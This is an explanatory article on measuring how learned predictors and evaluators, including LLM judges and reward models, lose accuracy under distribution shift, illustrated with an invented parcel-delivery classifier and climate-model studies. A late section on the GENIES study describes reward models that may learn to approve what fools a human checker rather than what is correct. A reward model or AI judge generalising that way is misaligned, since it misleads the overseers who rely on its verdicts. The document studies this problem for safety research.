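# Measuring how learned predictors and evaluators degrade outside their training environment

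## What a generalisation gap is, and why it matters for a model that judges

A generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error on cases like those it was trained on and its error on other kinds of cases. Such gaps can be large, and they appear when a tumour detector is used at a new hospital or a wildlife classifier is used with a new camera. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten data sets built around such changes, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) report that a model classifying land use from satellite images was right on 55% of images from the Americas and 33% of those from Africa.

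The gap matters more when the model's job is to judge something else. People use automated judges where checking by hand is too slow or too expensive, so they have little chance of noticing wrong verdicts.

### Predictors, environments and error

A *predictor* is any trained model that maps an input to a forecast, a score or a class. A *learned evaluator* is a predictor whose output someone uses as a verdict on something else, such as an answer, a plan or another model. Reward models are learned evaluators that score a model's answers, and the model then learns from those scores. Language models that grade other models' work are also learned evaluators, as are learned simulators, which predict what would happen if a robot carried out a given plan.

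An *environment* is a source of cases with its own inputs and relation between inputs and true answers. For example, a simulator with one range of settings is an environment, and so is a single hospital. The *training environment* is the one that supplied the training cases, and a *test environment* is a different one where the finished model is evaluated.

In an invented example, a simulated robot carries parcels to front doors, and a classifier uses the last camera image of each run to predict whether the robot delivered its parcel. The classifier is a predictor, and it is also a learned evaluator because engineers use its answers to grade the robot. It is wrong on 1% of the cases it trained on, 4% of new cases from the same simulator, and 29% of cases from a second simulator.

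A *loss* is a number for how wrong a single prediction is. For the parcel classifier the simplest choice is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one; for a model that forecasts distances it might be the squared difference between forecast and truth. The *expected error* of a predictor is its average loss over all the cases an environment could produce, with common cases counting for more than rare ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, writes it as

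$$R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the predictor, $\ell$ the loss, and $P_e$ the distribution from which environment $e$ draws its inputs $x$ and true answers $y$. Nobody can average over every possible case, so in practice people estimate this number from a sample.

### Two gaps with one name

The parcel classifier's error rises twice, for different reasons. It first rises from 1% to 4% within the same simulator. The 1% is the error on the training cases, and it is misleadingly low because the classifier was trained on their answers and partly fitted their quirks. The 4% is its *held-out error*, the error on unseen cases from the training environment. The error then rises to 29% because the simulator changes, and this is its *shifted error*.

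More data from the first simulator would help with the first step but might do little for the second. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) derives an upper limit on how badly a model can do in a new environment. The limit is a sum of terms, in which the term for ordinary learning error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number $n$ of training cases grows, but the terms for the difference between the environments do not depend on $n$.

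Without further qualification, the *generalisation gap* is the shifted error minus the held-out error:

$$G(f) = R_{\text{test}}(f) - R_{\text{train}}(f)$$

Here $R_{\text{train}}$ is the expected error in the training environment, estimated from held-out cases rather than the training cases. For the parcel classifier the gap is 29 − 4 = 25 percentage points. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses the same definition, but usage varies. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three quantities for image classifiers that are trained on clean pictures and then tested on degraded ones. In the parcel example these would be 3 points (training to held-out cases), 25 points (held-out to shifted) and 28 points (training to shifted). The 28-point figure combines the effects of memorisation and the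 change of environment, so when a paper uses "generalisation gap" without defining it, the reader has to find out which of the three it means.

A small gap doesn't prove that a model is good. A classifier that errs on 35% of cases in both simulators has no gap, but it does worse in the second simulator than the one that errs on 29% there. Nakai and colleagues give the same warning about choosing models by their gap. A large gap doesn't always mean the model is at fault, either. The second simulator may have a poorer camera, which would lead any classifier to make more errors. Some researchers therefore also compute a relative error, dividing the shifted error by that of a model trained in the test environment.

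### Three ways an environment can change

The standard vocabulary sorts changes of environment by what stays fixed.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the parcel example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How often each input occurs | The right answer for each input | Most runs in the second simulator take place at dusk; a parcel on the doormat still counts as delivered |
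| Label shift | How often each answer is the right one | What the cases behind each answer look like | The robot fails far more often in the second simulator, but its successes and failures look as they did before |
| Concept shift | The right answer for a given input | Nothing need stay the same | The first simulator accepts a parcel anywhere on the step, the second only on the mat, so one image has two right answers |

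Label shift can make a classifier unreliable. Suppose one in ten successes and one in ten failures produce a blurred image. If half of all runs succeed, a blurred image has a 50% chance of showing a success. If only one run in ten succeeds, that chance falls to 10%, and a classifier that still assumes 50% will pass many failures. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which calls this "prior probability shift", accordingly lists the probability of an answer given the input among the things that change. The same paper ranks concept shift as the hardest for any learning system, because the change lies outside the data the model learned from and no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the rule linking inputs to answers.

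Using one of these names does not establish that the change it describes happened. *From Approximation to Emergence* says the most common mistake is to name a shift without asking whether the part assumed to be stable really is. An engineer who blames dusk for the parcel classifier's errors has assumed that "delivery" means the same thing in both simulators.

Some inputs fall outside the scheme. Suppose it rains in the second simulator and never rained in the first. *From Approximation to Emergence* shows that the training data cannot determine the right answers for wet images, because two rules can agree on every dry image and disagree on every wet one. Training cases from the first simulator are identical under both rules, so the same learner produces the same classifier, which must be wrong on wet images under at least one of them. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of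 Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the amount of concept shift also has no definite value in this case, because the training environment contains no right answers for wet images to compare with the new ones. They propose matching each input in one environment with similar inputs in the other and comparing their answers.

A model may also have learned a shortcut. If the first simulator opened the front door after nearly every successful delivery, the classifier could score well by detecting the open door and ignoring the parcel. It would then make more errors in a second simulator where doors open at random, even though the rule for what counts as a successful delivery is the same.

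A shift in environment does not always produce a gap. While assembling their collection, Koh and colleagues examined several data sets, including product reviews from different categories and years, in which the environment changed but accuracy did not fall appreciably. The size of the shift and the loss of accuracy therefore need to be measured separately.

### "Train-test variance"

Some people use "train-test variance" to mean the size of the gap, here 25 points, but in statistics variance measures how widely results spread around their average.

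Scatter arises because training involves random choices, such as the model's starting weights and the order of the training cases. The *seed* is the number that fixes these choices, so changing it produces a different model from the same training procedure. Suppose the engineers train the parcel classifier with five seeds. All five versions err on about 4% of held-out cases, but in the second simulator they err on 12%, 19%, 29%, 38% and 47%. The average is still 29%, but an engineer who trained only once could have reported a gap as small as 8 points or as large as 43. Researchers use the term underspecification when the same training procedure yields models that perform alike in the training environment but differently outside it.

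Results also vary across environments. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, compared methods for training agents by trial and reward while changing different parts of the agents' environment. The methods' ranking depended on which part changed, and no method ranked first in every case.

Both meanings matter in practice. If all five parcel classifiers had error rates of 28% to 30%, the engineers could plan for a loss of 25 points. But the error rates ranged from 12% to 47%, so the average is a poor guide to how the classifier they train next month will perform.

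### When the predictor is the judge

All of this holds for any predictor, but a learned evaluator's errors also affect the decisions developers base on its verdicts. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a language-model judge as a function $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, which takes the item to be judged, $x$, and a context $C$, such as instructions or a marking scheme, and returns a verdict. Developers use these verdicts to compare models, to reward a model during training and to decide which machine-written data to keep. A wrong verdict can therefore lead to a wrong ranking, reward bad behaviour or let a bad example into the training data.

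Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, spells out an assumption behind these comparisons that people rarely state: as long as the judge stays fixed, a difference in judged success reflects a difference in actual success. Some arithmetic shows where it breaks. If a robot truly succeeds in a share $p$ of its runs, and the classifier accepts a share $a$ of the real deliveries and a share $b$ of the failures, then the judged success rate is

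$$q = b + (a - b)\,p$$

If robot A delivers 70% of its parcels and robot B delivers 80%, and the classifier accepts 95% of deliveries and 5% of failures for both, their judged success rates are 68% and 77%. The difference shrinks from ten points to nine, but B still ranks higher. If B instead sets its parcels down in a way that did not appear in the training images, and the classifier accepts only 75% of B's deliveries, B's judged rate drops to 61%, seven points below A's. Over equal numbers of runs by each robot, the classifier is still right 87% of the time, but it ranks the two robots in the wrong order.

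Statisticians call errors non-differential if they fall equally on both sides of a comparison, and differential if they depend on which side produced the case. Non-differential errors make the two sides harder to tell apart, while differential errors can shift the result in either direction. A change of environment that affects one competitor more than the other is a natural source of differential errors. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a similar 2025 result by Dorner and colleagues, which shows that a judge's bias can disturb a ranking even when its accuracy is high.

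Li had three language models judge 20 pairs of coding-agent versions and used the software's own tests as the reference. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and pair, the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In a comparison of two customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference because it penalised a procedural habit that the reference scoring ignored. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations for chat models, three different models ranked first depending on which of five judges did the scoring.

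Users could catch this by comparing verdicts with the truth, but most pipelines either treat a judge's output as the truth or apply rule-of-thumb corrections, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) identified 49 health-care studies that relied on language-model judges. Thirteen involved no human expert, and the median number of experts in the rest was three. Nearly three-quarters of the 49 studies did not test for bias.

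*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) covers 33 papers, of which 23 compare the judge with human ratings or reference answers in at least one language and eight make no such check. The checks often leave out languages the judge is used in. One team built a judge of dialogue for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English, so, as in the parcel example, they measured it in one setting and used it in another.

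A judge would do less damage if it reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong. *Calibration* is the agreement between a predictor's stated confidence and how often it is right. For example, a well-calibrated parcel classifier is right in nine out of ten runs where it reports 90% confidence. Calibration can also fail in a new environment. Nakai and colleagues note that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that this tendency can become more visible on degraded images.

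### What simulators offer and what they leave out

Measuring the 29% in the parcel example required knowing the right answer for every case in the second simulator. On a real street, a person would have to inspect each doorstep. A simulator stores the parcel's coordinates, so a short program can check thousands of verdicts with little effort. The experimenter can also dim the light without changing the robot, the camera or the doors, and so know what caused any drop in performance. Wibowo and colleagues note that the source of the shift in a controlled experiment is whatever the experimenter changed, but that identifying the source from data gathered elsewhere remains an open problem.

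Despite that control, a simulator's ground truth is only as good as its programmed rule. If the rule counts any parcel within a metre of the door as delivered, no test inside the simulator will reveal that residents disagree. Experimenters can also vary only the settings that the simulator has. Wibowo and colleagues add that strong performance under one kind of change does not establish strength under another, so the 25-point difference between two simulators does not measure the gap between either of them and a real street. Koh and colleagues value artificial shifts for clean, controlled analysis but raise the same concern about them. They cite image models that withstood artificial corruption but still lost accuracy on a new data set, and a training method that improved robustness on a standard image collection but consistently harmed it on satellite pictures.

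## Choosing the test environments

The 25-point gap in the parcel example is for one classifier moved between two particular simulators. Whether that is the right gap to measure depends on what the engineers want to claim. To claim that the classifier works in the second simulator, they only need cases from that simulator. To claim that it works in unseen simulators generally, they need to test it in several, because a single one might happen to be easy. To claim that it can handle poor light, they need two environments that differ only in light.

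Writing down the claim before running any experiments helps researchers avoid testing whichever setting is easiest to change and calling the result "robustness".

### What changes between environments

Wibowo and colleagues provide a checklist of the things that can change. They break one step of an agent's interaction with its environment into a chain. The world is in a state $s$, the agent receives an observation $o$, it takes an action $a$, the world moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent collects a reward $r$. The probability of the whole step is a product of five factors:

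$$p(s,o,a,s',r) = p(s)\;p(o\mid s)\;p(a\mid s,o)\;p(s'\mid s,a)\;p(r\mid s,a,s')$$

Each factor corresponds to a component that an experimenter can change while leaving the other four alone.

| Component | Factor | A change in the parcel example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | $p(s)$ at the start of a run | The houses have steeper steps |
| Observation | $p(o\mid s)$ | The camera sits lower on the robot |
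| Execution of actions ("policy implementation") | $p(a\mid s,o)$ | The same controller runs on a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers |
| Dynamics | $p(s'\mid s,a)$ | Parcels slide on wet steps |
| Reward | $p(r\mid s,a,s')$ | Only parcels on the mat count as delivered |

Some changes belong to a different component than one would expect. Random noise added to an action after the agent has chosen it counts as a change in dynamics. Repainting a wall changes the starting state, and adding a moving lamp changes the dynamics, so a test of "visual robustness" may leave the observation component unchanged. Wibowo and colleagues sorted eleven published experiments, which they chose as illustrations, and found none that changed observation or execution.

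The scheme was designed for agents, but it also works for a classifier that grades an agent, because the classifier's images come from the same chain. Changes to the first four components mostly affect which images the classifier receives. Changing the reward rule is a concept shift, because it affects which answers are correct.

They warn that robustness to one kind of change may not carry over to another, based partly on RL-ViGen, a 2023 benchmark in which agents learn from images and then face altered scenes. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, a method called PIE-G succeeded about 86% of the time in training conditions, 60% after a severe change of colours and 16% after a severe change of camera view. Another method, SGQN, succeeded about 89%, 32% and 51% of the time in the same conditions. An engineer who tested only colour changes would therefore choose PIE-G, even though SGQN did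 much better when the camera view changed.

Changes to the same component can have very different effects. In a driving simulator, the method SVEA was tested on two changes to the starting state. It scored slightly better than its training reference after a mild change of weather and lighting, but lost about 96% of its score on new road layouts. Wibowo and colleagues therefore want every claim of robustness to name both the component and the specific change.

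### Four designs

The design that requires the least work uses one held-out environment, as in the parcel example. *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance* (Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues, 2024) recommends running the same trained agent with and without a change that the experimenter introduces at a known moment. In a deterministic simulator with fixed seeds, the two runs are otherwise identical, so any difference between them is the effect of the change. Exact repetition can be difficult on graphics processors, however, and the result covers only one change in one environment.

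Engineers who have several environments can hide each one in turn, train on the rest and test on the hidden one. This method is called *leave-one-environment-out*. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) used it to compare training methods on seven image collections. One collection contains handwritten digits rotated to six angles from 0° to 75°, and each angle is an environment. Ordinary training, which minimises average error, gave about 99% accuracy on each of the four middle angles, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. This is probably because the training data include angles on both sides of a hidden middle angle, whereas the model has to extrapolate to reach either end.

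The average over the six angles, 98.0%, mixes these two situations, so the result for each environment is worth reporting separately. It also averages over six models, each trained without one environment, while the engineers would probably release a seventh model trained on all six environments. Using the average as a forecast for a new environment assumes that the new one comes from the same pool as the old ones.

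A *graded series* changes one setting in steps to show where performance starts to fail. In the robot-hand tasks, PIE-G lost about 17% of its success rate under a mild change of camera view and 81% under a severe one. The mild test alone would have looked reassuring. However, the series does not measure the effect of other settings. Wibowo and colleagues also warn that "easy" and "hard" do not mark the same amount of change in different components.

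In the *full grid*, each environment serves once as the training environment, and engineers test the resulting model in all of them. Suppose they add a third simulator to the parcel example and obtain these error rates:

| Trained in | Tested in first | Tested in second | Tested in third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First simulator | 4% | 29% | 9% |
| Second simulator | 7% | 14% | 12% |
| Third simulator | 10% | 33% | 5% |

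The second simulator is difficult for every classifier, including the one trained there. Moving from the first simulator to the second raises the error by 25 points, but moving the other way lowers it by 7. Testing only one pair in one direction would not have revealed either result.

A grid of $k$ environments requires $k$ training runs and $k^2$ tests per seed, so ten simulators and five seeds require 50 training runs and 500 tests. The grid also covers only models trained in one environment each, and a model trained on a mixture can behave differently. In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that image-based agents trained separately averaged 48.4 in their own environments, while a single agent trained on the whole mixture averaged 43.2. When the researchers replaced the images with text descriptions of the same tasks, the loss from mixing almost disappeared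 (70.4 for separate training, 69.5 for the mixture).

### Measuring how far apart two environments are

A *shift distance* measures how different the data from two environments are, without using any model's errors on the task. Engineers can use it to space the environments in a graded series and to check that two supposedly different simulators really differ.

*Energy distance* compares the typical distance between cases from different environments with the typical distance between cases from the same one. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the first environment, and $Y$ and $Y'$ from the second, then

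$$D(P,Q) = 2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-Y\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert - \mathbb{E}\lVert Y-Y'\rVert$$

The energy distance between two simulators is twice the average difference between their outputs, minus the average difference between two independent outputs of each simulator. Suppose image brightness is 6 or 8 with equal probability in the first simulator, and 2 or 4 in the second. The average difference between simulators is 4 and the average difference within each is 1, so the distance is 8 − 1 − 1 = 6. Some researchers take the square root of this value. The distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Its size depends on the units, so engineers should first put all the measurements on a common scale. For images, distances between raw pixels mean little, so it is better to compare features extracted by a network.

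*Proxy A-distance* takes a different route. The engineers mix equal numbers of cases from both environments and train a classifier to tell which environment each case came from. If its error on new cases is $e$, then

$$d_A = 2(1-2e)$$

The distance is 0 when the classifier can only guess, with an error of 50%, and 2 when it makes no errors. In *SIMSHIFT*, Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) report a distance of 1.765 for a medium-sized shift in a simulation of hot-rolled steel. Halving this gives $1-2e = 0.8825$, so the error $e$ is about 0.059, and the classifier names the wrong environment roughly 6% of the time.

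This number has no units, so it is easy to compare across data sets, but it cannot rise above 2. Once the classifier is almost always right, the number is nearly the same for a large shift and an enormous one. It also depends on the classifier, since a weak one may miss a difference that a stronger one would find.

Both measures depend on the data they are computed from. Setinek and colleagues used the true outputs of their simulations, whereas a distance computed from inputs alone cannot detect a concept shift. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the true side. After the change, it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera now mirrors the scene, so the agent still sees "left" in 70% of runs. Both distances would be zero if computed from the observations alone, but clearly positive if computed from states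 and observations together.

It is just as easy to mistake a harmless difference between environments for an important one. If the second simulator printed a small logo in the corner of every image, the proxy A-distance would reach its maximum of 2 even if the parcel classifier ignored the logo.

### How many training environments

The gap between training and test performance depends on how varied the training was, as well as on the test. Early evidence comes from Procgen, a set of 16 simple video games with automatically generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 levels and tested them on levels they had not seen. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels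 became competent at the first several, but their scores when levels came in a random order showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

Procgen's training and test levels come from the same generator, so the experiment measures a narrower kind of transfer than moving to a different game would. Later work varied the environments more. In *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up and place objects in 1 to 50 generated scenes, then tested it in 50 others.

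| Training scenes | Success in training scenes | Success in new scenes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 53.2% | 41.1 points |
| 50 | 80.5% | 77.9% | 2.6 points |

The gap between performance in the training scenes and in new scenes shrank by 38.5 points. Better performance in new scenes accounted for 24.7 of those points, and worse performance in the training scenes accounted for the other 13.8. Reporting only the gap would therefore overstate the benefit of variety by more than half.

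Adding training environments does not always improve performance. *Agent-World* (2026), a project on agents that use software tools, reports that the average score on four tests rose steadily from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with almost 2,000, with smaller gains after 500. But Zhu and colleagues found that success in unseen environments peaked at 36.4% with 60 training environments and fell to 23.6% with 160. They kept the total computing budget fixed, so each added environment left less training for the others. They also found that some environments trained the model in conflicting directions. A subset of 30 environments, selected to cover many abilities with little overlap or conflict, could beat the full pool of 200.

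*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) argues that training on more tasks inside one fixed environment does not, in general, teach an agent to adapt to others, because the environment's rules never change. Similarly, ten thousand test runs in the second simulator give a precise error rate for that simulator, but not for other environments.

### Leakage and tuning

*Leakage* occurs when information from the test environment reaches the model during training, and it makes the gap look smaller than it is. For example, the usual version of the rotated digits collection rotates the same 1,000 digits to every angle, so a model tested on a new angle has already seen each digit at the other angles. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data and divided the digits among the angles so that no digit appeared twice.

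For the parcel classifier, the equivalent mistake would be to use the same houses in both simulators. The classifier could learn in the first simulator that one blue door usually goes with a successful delivery, then rely on that in the second. But using the same houses also lets the engineers compare results between the simulators without differences between houses affecting the comparison. They can keep this advantage if they set some houses aside before training and use only those houses for testing in both simulators.

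If one program generates both the training scenes and the test scenes, the model may also come to rely on patterns specific to that program. Choi and colleagues therefore added test scenes with objects from two other sources, one of them a collection of scanned real objects. The organisers of a 2020 contest based on Procgen created four extra hold-out games for scoring the entries, according to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021). Researchers who know how the test environment will differ can also build that difference into the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore ruled out adding rotated copies of the training images when the test itself consisted of rotation.

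A less obvious leak comes from *tuning*, the choice of settings such as the learning rate. Engineers usually train many versions and keep the best. If they pick the version that does best in the test environment, its score there is no longer a fair estimate of how it will do in an unseen environment.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks to measure how the choice of tuning data affects results. They selected among the networks by accuracy on held-out cases from the training environments, by accuracy on each training environment when it was left out of training, or by accuracy in the test environment. Tuning on the test environment added about two points of accuracy on average. It raised the accuracy of invariant risk minimisation on a collection of coloured digits from 51.8% to 70.2%. Across all seven collections, the method went from one point behind ordinary training to slightly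 ahead, so which method appeared better depended on how they were tuned.

These figures came from a limited form of the practice. The researchers allowed each method only 20 evaluations on the test environment and did not let anyone choose when to stop training by its test score. They ask others to label such results clearly and limit access in a similar way. It is safer to reserve some environments for tuning and use the final test environment only after fixing every setting.

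Tuning without the test environment has its own difficulty, because it requires guessing how the unseen environment will resemble the known ones. Ordinary training averaged 63.8% accuracy when tuned by hiding each training environment in turn, and 67.0% when tuned with a simpler check on held-out cases from the training environments, even though the first method seems closest to the real test.

### When nobody can label the target

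All of these designs need known correct answers in the test environment. Sometimes nobody has them, for instance when a reward model has to score research that no available expert can check. Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed testing on shifts that resemble the one of interest but where answers can still be labelled. They argue that if a reward model trained on simple mathematics also judges university-level answers well, it is more likely to judge answers to even harder problems well.

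Clymer and colleagues built 69 shifts between training and test environments. One reward model, trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks, was right 84% of the time on questions about US history. They call this result misleading because, on the history questions, the answer that followed the instruction was usually also the one that sounded more like ordinary internet text, so a high score doesn't show which of the two the model preferred. In other tests, they wrote questions in which the two conflicted, for example by mentioning a $100 payment for disobeying, and the models often preferred the familiar-sounding answer.

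The analogy may fail because a reward model might have learned to approve whatever a human checker would approve, instead of what is correct. The two rules agree on every case that checkers label correctly and differ on the cases that checkers get wrong, which are the cases that motivated the tests. An experimenter can tell which rule the model learned only by finding questions with known answers that would fool an ordinary checker, and those questions may not resemble the real target. Clymer and colleagues claim only a loose analogy and acknowledge that their data pair clearly good answers with clearly bad ones, which real data seldom do.

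A failure on an analogous shift is therefore more informative than a success. If a reward model fails to generalize from easy problems to moderately hard ones, we have little reason to trust it on problems nobody can check. Such failures were common in 2023, when even the better training methods did about as well as random guessing, or worse, on 6 of the 15 hardest shifts.

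## Computing the gap and allowing for a harder test environment

The parcel classifier's error rate rises from 4% in the first simulator to 29% in the second, a gap of 25 points, for two reasons. Deliveries are harder to judge in the second simulator, where even a classifier trained in that simulator gets 14% of cases wrong. Some of what the parcel classifier learned in the first simulator also does not apply in the second.

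### Four ways to state the loss

Let $h$ be a model's held-out error and $s$ its shifted error. Let $r$ be the error of a *reference model*, a model of the same kind trained in the test environment and tested on the same cases as the first model.

| Measure | Formula | Parcel classifier, first to second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | $s - h$ | 25 points |
| Percentage drop in accuracy | $100\,(s-h)/(1-h)$ | 26% |
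| Ratio of shifted to held-out error | $s/h$ | 7.25 |
| Relative error | $s/r$ | 2.07 |

The first three measures use only $h$ and $s$, so they cannot separate the two sources. With a reference model, the engineers can split the ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{s}{h} = \frac{r}{h}\times\frac{s}{r}$$

The parcel classifier's error rises from 4% to 29%, a factor of 7.25. The second simulator's difficulty multiplies the error by 3.5, from 4% to 14%, and failed transfer multiplies it by a further 2.07, from 14% to 29%. Difficulty accounts for 10 points of the 25-point drop in accuracy, and failed transfer for the other 15.

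Without a reference model, a failure to transfer can even look like an improvement. The classifier trained on the second simulator has an error rate of 14% there and 7% on the first simulator. But the one trained on the first simulator has an error rate of just 4% there, so the transferred classifier's relative error is 1.75, only slightly better than that of the classifier transferred in the opposite direction.

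The size of a relative change depends on whether it is computed from accuracy or error. If accuracy falls from 96% to 71%, the relative drop in accuracy is 26%, but error rises by 625%, from 4% to 29%. Ratios also become unstable when the denominator is tiny. If the reference model errs on 0.1% of cases and the moved model on 0.5%, the relative error is 5, although the difference is less than half a percentage point. Reporting the raw errors next to any ratio is safest.

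*Marginalized Denoising Autoencoders for Domain Adaptation*, a 2012 paper on classifiers moved between categories of Amazon data, calls the relative error $s/r$ the "transfer ratio" and the difference $s-r$ the "transfer loss". It averages the ratios because a few very difficult tasks would dominate an average of the differences. In *No Epoch Like the Present*, Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues (2026) apply the same ratio to 336 climate models because some conditions are inherently harder to predict than others. A ratio of 1 means that the moved model does as well as one trained in the test environment. The ratio can fall below 1 when the training environment's data is better for learning the task than the test environment's own data.

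### A neural network moved between two simulated climates

Climate models divide the atmosphere into columns roughly 100 kilometres wide. Individual clouds are much smaller, so modellers need a rule to estimate how clouds, radiation and turbulence heat and moisten the air inside each column. In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler, Gentine and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks to make that estimate.

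Their data came from simulations of an ocean-covered planet. Each coarse column contained a small, detailed cloud model, whose output served as the right answer. The researchers set the sea surface 4°C colder than a present-day reference in one simulation and 4°C warmer in another. They tested models trained in the cold world on cases from the warm one. The figures below are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

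| Model | Trained and tested cold | Trained cold, tested warm | Ratio to held-out error | Same kind of model, trained and tested warm | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, raw inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 12.6 | 362 | 6.0 |
| Neural network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 2.5 | 355 | 1.2 |
| Linear regression, raw inputs | 288 | 759 | 2.6 | 643 | 1.2 |

The raw-input network's error rises by a factor of 12.6 in the warm world. A network trained there has an error of 362, so a factor of 2.1 comes from the warm world being harder and a factor of 6.0 from failed transfer. These factors are ratios of squared errors. Many studies take square roots, which would turn the relative error of 6.0 into 2.4, so relative errors are comparable only when they use the same kind of loss.

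Linear regression, which can only add up weighted inputs, has a much higher error than the network in the cold world (288 against 172) and a much lower error in the warm one (759 against 2,167). A modeller who chose between them on held-out error from the cold world would choose the wrong one for a warmer climate. Beucler and colleagues attribute the difference to the regression's small number of adjustable weights, which limits both how well it fits the cold world and how large its errors become elsewhere.

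The last column shows a weakness of relative error. Linear regression and the transformed-input network both score 1.2, although the regression's error in the warm world is almost twice as large. Each is close to the best that its own kind of model achieves there, but linear regression does poorly in the warm world wherever it trains. Dividing by one common reference is better for comparing different kinds of model. Using the warm-trained network's error of 362 as that reference gives relative errors of 6.0, 1.2 and 2.1 for the three models.

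Moving in the opposite direction, to an easier environment, hides the degradation, as in the parcel example. The raw-input network trained in the warm world has an error of 362 there and 386 in the cold world, which looks like almost perfect transfer. But a cold-trained network has an error of only 172 in the cold world, so the warm-trained network's relative error is 2.2. The warm-trained linear regression even appears to improve, with its error falling from 643 to 328.

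A third simulation added continents. The network trained in the cold ocean world had an error of 1,098 in an equally cold world with land, 6.4 times its held-out error of 172. A network trained in the world with land had an error of 116 there, which suggests that the test environment was easier than the ocean world. The ratio to held-out error therefore understates the failure. The relative error, 1,098 divided by 116, is about 9.5.

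### Inputs that mean the same thing in both climates

The network failed in the warm world partly because it met input values it had never seen. Warm air can hold far more water vapour than cold air, so the amount of vapour in the warm world often lay outside the range in the training data. Beucler and colleagues replaced three inputs with quantities that vary less between climates:

- Relative humidity, the amount of vapour as a share of the maximum the air can hold, replaced the amount of vapour. It stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate.
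- The buoyancy of a rising plume of air replaced temperature.
- For the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface, they used a version that divides out how dry the air near the surface is. What remains depends mainly on wind.

The first change alone cut the error in the warm tropics by a factor of five to ten. All three together cut the relative error for the whole planet from 6.0 to 1.2. The researchers fixed the formulas in advance and ranked the candidates by how well networks trained on the cold world performed on the present-day one. They reserved the warm world for the final test, which avoids the tuning leak described earlier.

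The transformations helped less with continents, where the relative error fell from about 9.5 to 2.6. Dropout and batch normalisation, two standard methods against overfitting, cut the raw-input network's error in the world with land from 1,098 to 258 but raised its error in the warm ocean world from 2,167 to 3,225.

Finding such formulas takes expertise and trial and error. *CERA* (Liu and O'Gorman, 2025) trains a network to find its own. An encoder turns the temperature and moisture at each height into three numbers. Training penalises differences between the two climates in the distributions of two of these numbers, and a second network predicts from those two alone. The system needs inputs from the warmer climate but not the correct outputs for them.

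Liu and O'Gorman report $R^2$, the share of variation in the correct values that the predictions explain. Between the training climate and one 4°C warmer, $R^2$ fell from 0.72 to 0.26 with raw inputs, from 0.72 to 0.46 with hand-made inputs, and from 0.75 to 0.53 with CERA. In a second comparison, with outputs matched to those of the earlier study, CERA and the hand-made inputs did about equally well in the warmer climate.

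Liu and O'Gorman tested all three methods on the same warm cases, so the methods' ranking there is fair. But they do not report a network trained in the warmer world, so we can't tell how much of CERA's fall from 0.75 to 0.53 is failed transfer. $R^2$ adjusts for answers that vary more in one climate than in another, but not for variation that is harder to predict.

### When no reference model is available

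A fair reference model needs about as much labelled training data from the test environment as the original model had from its own training environment. Engineers can generate this data in a simulator but usually cannot elsewhere. Koh and colleagues could not do so for any of the ten data sets in WILDS, so they used several substitutes.

The best of these is to train on a mixture of both environments and test only on the new one. In one data set, models learn to find heads of wheat in photographs from Europe and are tested on photographs from North America. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, which makes the heads harder to pick out, so comparing scores between the two continents would confuse harder images with failed transfer. On the North American images, a model trained on both continents scored 63.3%, and one trained only on Europe scored 49.6%. The 13.7-point difference is probably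 a low estimate of the loss from failed transfer, because the mixed model had to fit both continents at once. Koh and colleagues also chose its training settings for performance on shifted data.

Ordinary held-out error is an acceptable substitute when the environments are interchangeable. WILDS includes photographs from many automatic wildlife cameras, and the cameras are split at random into training and test groups. Neither group should be harder on average, so the difference between held-out and shifted error mostly reflects how well the predictor transfers to new cameras. This reasoning would not apply to two simulators that engineers built to differ.

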